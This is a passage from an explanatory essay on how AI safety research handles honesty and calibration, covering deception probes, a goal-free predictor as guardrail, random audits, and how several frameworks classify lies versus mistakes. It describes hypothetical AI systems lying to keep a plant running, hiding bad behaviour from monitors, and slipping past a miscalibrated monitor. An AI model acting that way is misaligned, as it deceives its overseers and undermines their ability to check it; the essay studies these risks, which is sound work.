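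Role-play makes it harder to label replies as lies. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK benchmark that casts the model as an agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini wrote its reply like a scene in a novel, describing its posture and expression. When they asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. A probe that gave no warning here might have missed a lie or correctly classified the reply as fiction.

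A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

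Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Detecting known falsehoods avoids questions about intent but still requires knowing what the model believes. Using the model's written reasoning to label examples misses deception that it doesn't write down. Researchers could train a belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model had adopted it. Studying ordinary use gives more realistic cases, but each one has more possible explanations. Probes trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but point out that nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

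A probe also works only if different acts of deception share some internal pattern. Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may often make such moves, finding each through a general search, without any component that represents discovered attacks. A system that chooses its reports by their consequences might likewise deceive people without any distinctive "deception" signal. Relying on a probe therefore means assuming that lies told in pursuit of a system's own goals internally resemble the lies in the probe's training examples.

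Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, think the approach is still worth much more investment. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), they argue that a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can't use knowledge the model never expresses. They also suggest asking the model, for example, whether it answered as a fully informed user would expect, supplying "yes" as its reply, and checking whether that "yes" registers as a lie. If detectors still worked when developers trained models against them, they could help to produce aligned systems as well as monitor them, but the researchers say the field hasn't reached that point.

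### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system with no objective in the world that a false report could serve. It would be "non-agentic", meaning that it would explain and predict events without acting to bring them about.

Building a system without goals takes care, because its predictions can affect the world. If a trusted system predicts that a supplier will go bankrupt, customers may leave and cause the bankruptcy. A system rewarded for accurate predictions could therefore learn to prefer self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world, and letting people ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody acted on the answer. They present these measures as ways to reduce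 the risk that goals emerge, and don't claim to prove that none will.

Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail on a system that does have goals. Before the scheduling system carries out a plan, the predictor would estimate the probability that the plan causes serious harm, and a program would block the plan if the estimate was above, say, 1%. The guardrail depends heavily on calibration, since the limit gives little protection if plans rated at 1% cause harm 10% of the time.

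Calibration over all possible plans isn't enough either. Suppose the predictor gives each of 10,000 schedules a 1% risk of being dangerous, and exactly 100 of them are. Its figures are perfectly calibrated, but if those 100 also produce the most output because they skip essential maintenance, a scheduling system that maximises output will always choose one of them. The SmartVault has the same weakness, since its search picks out plans that look better than they are. A good predictor could partly correct for this by taking into account that the scheduling system chose the plan and what criteria it used, but this would require a fairly accurate model of that system's goals.

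The human simulator is also a problem for Scientist AI. The SmartVault's predictor has no goals concerning the diamond, yet a reporter attached to it can give false answers. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to Scientist AI. If its training leaves open whether it should predict the truth or what well-informed people would say, it may predict what people would say. A system without goals has no motive for strategic deception, but this doesn't ensure that its answers reflect the information it has.

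Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding systems that choose plans nobody understands, but they feared that someone would build such systems anyway because they would be effective. A guardrail partly answers this practical objection by letting people use a goal-free predictor alongside an agent, though the people running the agent would still have to accept the predictor's vetoes.

### When a report works as an instrument

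A pressure gauge has no stake in its readings, the engineer can test it, and the spring that moves the needle at known pressures moves it at others. A system's reports can work as an instrument under similar conditions:

1. The system's incentive in reporting is separate from its task.
2. People can check some of the reports.
3. Honesty carries over to the reports that nobody can check.

Separate incentives are of little use without checks, because whoever rewards honesty must sometimes be able to tell an honest report from a dishonest one. But the engineer doesn't need to check every report. She could collect the system's estimates for all the plant's valves, then choose 50 at random and dismantle them. If the system had clearly misreported 10% of the valves, the chance of missing every case would be about 0.5%. If it had misreported 1%, the chance would be about 60%. She must choose the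 valves after collecting the reports, so that the system can't be honest only about the ones she will inspect.

This works for reports that someone could check, even if nobody does. It doesn't help with questions that no inspection can settle in time, such as whether the system would resist an attempt to shut it down next year. For those, the engineer has to rely on the system being as honest as it is on other questions. Experiments can give evidence for or against this by withholding a kind of misconduct from training and testing for it later, as Dietz and colleagues did, but somebody always knows the answer in the test cases.

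Someone reading a gauge can extrapolate beyond the readings she has checked because she knows how the spring works. But if a reporter has answered every checkable question correctly, she can't tell from its record whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. Developers can separate a system's incentives and arrange random checks without changing what it pursues in its main task. Whether its honesty carries over to questions they can't check depends on what training has taught it to aim for when it answers, which the 2021 division treats as a question for alignment.

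## Where other safety frameworks place honesty and calibration

The four-area division is one way to sort AI safety research. Other researchers start from how an assistant should behave, or from whether a system knows it is causing harm, so they put honesty and calibration under different headings. Some of these differences reflect disagreements about AI systems, and others are only choices about how to organize the research.

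### Honesty as part of an assistant's character

In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and counted calibration as part of honesty. Researchers often use these three criteria, "HHH" for short, to summarise what alignment means for a language model.

Under this approach, honesty is part of alignment by definition. Alignment is about what sort of assistant developers should build, and a good assistant doesn't lie or sound more certain than it should. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the two companies want their models to behave, take the same approach.

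A list of traits makes conflicts between them easy to see, such as when an assistant stays honest by refusing to answer but isn't helpful. Yang and colleagues also point out that people usually decide what counts as a harmful answer, and can do so without knowing which model wrote it. To judge honesty, however, an evaluator has to know something about the model, because "I don't know" may be honest from one model and false modesty from another.

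The list is less useful for finding out why an assistant falls short. An overconfident assistant and a lying one both lack honesty in this broad sense, but the overconfident one needs better calibration, while the lying one may need different goals. The list is also of little use for systems that aren't assistants, such as a hospital's image classifier.

### Honesty as knowing one's limits

Some machine learning researchers have narrowed the word "honesty" until it means little more than calibration. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, define honesty alignment as a model's ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge and express calibrated confidence. For a question q, their target is

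confidence(q) = expected accuracy(q),

where expected accuracy is the share of right answers the model would give if someone asked it q over and over. The model should report this figure before it answers, so that it can abstain or look something up when the figure is low.

Checking hundreds of thousands of answers is expensive, so Ni and colleagues train the model in two stages. They first sample 20 answers to each question and measure the share that agree with the model's default answer, called self-consistency, which requires no answer key. They train the model to predict this share, then correct the predictions using a small set of questions with known answers. With 1,000 such questions, the method performed about 98% as well as it did with more than 560,000.

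"Honesty alignment" covers both stages, but they teach different things. Suppose the model's default answer to a question is wrong, 18 of the 20 samples repeat it, and the other two are right. The model learns to report 90% confidence in the first stage and 10% in the second. The 90% measures how consistently the model repeats its answer, which is closer to honesty as Evans and colleagues define it, while the 10% measures how often the model is right.

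"Alignment" is also an odd name for this method, because Ni and colleagues aren't trying to change what the model pursues. They freeze its original weights to protect its existing abilities, and train only a small set of added weights and a component that outputs the confidence figure. The result works much like a gauge, so most of this work would count as monitoring under the four-area division.

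This usage makes progress easy to measure, but it hides almost all deliberate falsehoods. Suppose a model answered 100 questions correctly before Yang and colleagues' honesty training, and afterwards gives false answers to 20 of them. Its honesty score doesn't change, because only refusals lower the score on questions the model could already answer. Yang and colleagues treat new wrong answers as a loss of ability and measure them separately as accuracy. That is sensible for trivia questions, where the model has no incentive to lie. But if the model had a reason to lie about those 20 questions, the evaluators would record its lies as a loss of knowledge, with no change in honesty.

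### Whether the system knows it is causing harm

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, sorts risks by who or what is at fault. The lead author of its plan is Rohin Shah, whose newsletter carried Hendrycks's comments on the 2021 paper. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four risks:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm.
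- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developers didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues don't give honesty its own heading. They put lies under misalignment and errors the system doesn't know about under mistakes. Their first example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong. Their example of a mistake from ordinary use is a system that took a joke seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

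The same sentence can therefore count as either misalignment or a mistake. Suppose the chemical plant's system tells the engineer, "The high-pressure alarm is working," when someone has switched it off. If the system has read a log showing that the alarm is off and makes the claim anyway to keep production going, this is misalignment. If it has no information about the alarm and fills the gap with a plausible sentence, it has hallucinated, which at first sight is a mistake.

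The second verdict is less secure than it looks because Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. In their fuller definition, misalignment means causing harm for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason lies in the system or its training, and the system could in principle predict it. A reason counts as predictable if researchers could train a probe to find it in the system's internal states, even if the system can't put it into words. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the surroundings, as when a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

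Many hallucinations have internal causes. Kalai and colleagues attribute a large share of them to tests that reward guessing, which is a flaw in the training signal. Ni and colleagues' method suggests that a model's internal states often contain information about whether it is about to answer incorrectly. If a system made up the state of the alarm, its internal states may therefore have indicated that it was guessing. The table applies both definitions to four ways the system could make the same false statement about the alarm.

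| What happened | Short definition | Fuller definition |
|---|---|---|
| The system read that the alarm was off and hid this to keep production going | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| The system had no information and guessed, because training had rewarded guessing | Mistake | Probably misalignment |
| Training had rewarded approvals until the system sincerely came to believe that alarms were working | Mistake | Misalignment |
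| A technician switched the alarm off an hour ago and told only a colleague | Mistake | Mistake |

The sincere believer resembles a trading system that Shah and colleagues describe, which earns rewards for making money and loses them when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training might then select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. That system would pass an honesty test, but Shah and colleagues still count it as misaligned. Evans and colleagues' warning about strategic delusion concerns the same sort of case.

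The remedies depend on whether a failure is classed as misalignment or a mistake. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using other AI systems to help people judge its outputs. They then restrict the model's access and monitor it constantly, as a company would with an untrusted employee. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, keeping them away from decisions with extreme stakes, checking actions automatically before they are carried out, and deploying in stages. They otherwise leave mistakes out of their plan, because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause harm on the scale of humanity as a whole.

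Shah and colleagues discuss calibration separately, under "uncertainty", which they list with interpretability among research areas that strengthen other defences. In training, developers can use a model's uncertainty to find the new examples that would teach it most. In monitoring, a system that uses little compute can check every output and pass those it is uncertain about to a more capable system that uses more.

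Suppose the cheap monitor clears 10,000 outputs with 99% confidence that each is harmless. If it is well calibrated, about 100 of them are harmful. If only 97% of such outputs are actually harmless, about 300 are harmful, and none of them reach the expensive monitor. The cheap monitor's overconfidence weakens the defence against misaligned systems, even though the monitor itself is not misaligned.

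Shah and colleagues also give a reason to keep detection and training separate. Developers may want to avoid rewarding a system for passing its monitor's checks, since the system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A lie detector could therefore lose its value as a monitor if developers also used it for alignment.

The division by knowledge makes the difference between a lying system and an ignorant one clear. It draws less attention to everyday errors because the plan is about severe harm, and even a fatal self-driving car crash isn't severe enough to count. Most of the overconfident answers that could hurt someone at the chemical plant wouldn't count either.

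### The stage at which developers do the work

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It sorts research by when people do it. Risk assessment informs decisions about whether to build or release a system, development covers building it, and control covers monitoring and intervening after release. Hendrycks and Steinhardt contributed to the document, which draws on the 2021 four-area paper and Shah and colleagues' plan.

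"Truthfulness and honesty" is a topic in the development category, which covers designing and building systems. Monitoring is in the control category, with filters, event logs and anomaly detectors. The contributors thus separated honesty from monitoring, which the four-area paper had grouped together, but they didn't say that honesty is a matter of a system's goals. They put honesty under development because developers can work on it by choosing better training data or designing systems that cite sources for their claims. The entry doesn't mention calibration.

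The entry treats a system's false statement as incompetence if the system believes it and as dishonesty if it doesn't. When researchers can't tell which is the case, the entry calls honesty "operationally undefined", a useful warning for anyone reading a score on an honesty test.

A division by stage sorts tools by when people use them. A probe trained to detect lies counts as verification, which is part of development, when developers use it to check a model before release, and as control when they leave it running after release. The same applies to reading a model's written reasoning. In 2025, the contributors discussed the faithfulness of that reasoning mainly under verification. In the 2026 edition, they moved the topic to control, where people use the reasoning to monitor systems in use.

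The boundary between design and control also depends on what counts as the system. The contributors give the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, which is design if one regards it as part of the system and control if one regards it as an addition. The honest persona that Dietz and colleagues trained is harder to classify because it shares nearly all its weights with the model it reviews. One could reasonably call it a feature of the model or a monitor attached to it.

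The 2026 edition keeps honesty under development and reports that hallucinations by the most advanced models have become less common, while researchers have documented separate cases of strategic dishonesty. If both trends continue, strategic dishonesty will make up a larger share of the remaining false statements. The contributors have also become more careful about reading beliefs from a model's internal states. In 2025 they wrote that such methods can sometimes "determine" what a system takes to be true, and in 2026 that the methods can "suggest" it.

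The later edition also explains why it doesn't rely on a theory of goals. Scientists don't yet understand what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice most alignment research is about behaviour. Researchers who disagree about whether a model has goals can still agree on whether a piece of work comes before or after release. But classifying work by stage gives them no way to tell when a fix at one stage has failed because of a motive that training produced at another.

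### Published reports on new models

The companies that release large models also publish system cards, which report on tests of each model. These are organised largely by test, so honesty and calibration tend to appear under whichever tests measure them. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, for example, reports a lie rate and a calibration error separately. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives two reasons for measuring deception of users, which would fit different areas of the 2021 division. The first is that deception harms supervision, which is a monitoring concern. The second is that it may reveal something about the model's priorities, which is an alignment concern.

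Organising a report by test lets readers compare models without accepting anyone's theory of deception. But the report then leaves out any failure that nobody tests for. Few of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed cover true statements that mislead, for example, so a model could become much better at misleading people this way without any change in its published scores.

### Different questions or a wrong division

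One could conclude that these frameworks don't disagree, because they can classify the same topics differently for different purposes without either being wrong. The papers mostly present their own categories this way. Shah and colleagues write that their four risks overlap and leave gaps, and that they grouped the risks by which remedies would help. The Singapore Consensus does not claim that its definitions are better than others.

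This is too generous if people use a framework to decide what to work on. Shah and colleagues' own standard is that the problems in a group should share remedies, so a heading that groups problems with different remedies is open to criticism. An overconfident model and a model that misreports its confidence to get its way need different remedies. If a framework classes both as failures of honesty and its only remedy is better calibration, it divides the problem wrongly for any system that might have a reason to lie.

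Shah and colleagues' broad notion of knowledge only partly meets this standard. Better feedback in training should help against both lies and guesses that training encouraged, which is a reason to group them. But treating a system as an untrusted employee does little if it merely guesses too often, because it won't hide its guesses, and its users need an accurate statement of confidence. The short definition, which separates knowing from not knowing in the ordinary sense, is a better guide to the second line of defence than the fuller one.

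Most of this variety is harmless, but carrying a result from one framework to another is dangerous. Suppose a company announces that its model has achieved near-optimal "honesty alignment" in Ni and colleagues' sense. The company has shown only that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions, and it could have shown this without testing the model in any situation where lying would benefit it. But a manager who thinks of honesty as a character trait may take the announcement to mean that the model doesn't lie.

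### Who has to deal with a false answer

Classification also affects who handles a failure. Suppose the engineer reports that the system told her the alarm was working when it wasn't. A developer who follows Ni and colleagues will ask the system the same question 20 times, find that it is often wrong about alarms, and lower the system's confidence on that subject. A developer who treats honesty as part of the assistant's character will give the report to the people who train the assistant's conduct. Under Shah and colleagues' division, nobody can assign the report until someone finds out whether the system knew the alarm wasn't working.

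That inquiry also helps settle who is responsible. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the model, which developers can find by examining the model itself. To understand a mistake, someone has to look at where and how people use the system. They give the example of hospitals, where staff often pass on important information by word of mouth. A system that sees only the digital records may give bad advice through no fault in its training. The same is true in the case of the technician who switched off the alarm and told only a colleague. Retraining the model won't help there, so the plant's managers have to make sure that information about such changes reaches the system.

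The first and easiest check is whether the system had access to the log. If it did, the developer can ask about the alarm several times in neutral conditions, a method Ren and colleagues use in their benchmark. If the system answers correctly in those conditions but falsely when the truth would stop production, more documents won't solve the problem, and the people who design its training should take over the case. If it gives the same wrong answer in every condition, it more likely lacks the knowledge, although a system that lies consistently would produce the same results.

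If these checks are skipped, a team that handles hallucinations might add the log to the system's reference documents, see a correct answer in its next test, and close the case. But if the system had already read the log, the team has fixed nothing, and the correct answer may show only that the system had no reason to lie during the test.

The table below shows what each framework bases its categories on, where it places honesty and calibration, and what it makes hard to see.

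| Framework | Deciding question | Honesty | Calibration | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | How should an assistant behave? | One of three parts of alignment | Part of honesty | Why an assistant falls short |
| Yang and colleagues; Ni and colleagues | Does the model know its limits? | Admitting ignorance or giving calibrated confidence | A finer-grained form of honesty, or most of its definition | Deliberate falsehoods |
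| Shah and colleagues | Does the system know it is causing harm? | No separate heading; lies are misalignment | Under "uncertainty", as support for training and monitoring | Everyday errors |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | When do people do the work? | Under development | Not mentioned in the entry on honesty | Motives that connect failures at different stages |
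| System cards from OpenAI and xAI | What did the company test? | Rates of lies and false claims | A separate test, where reported | Failures that nobody tests for |
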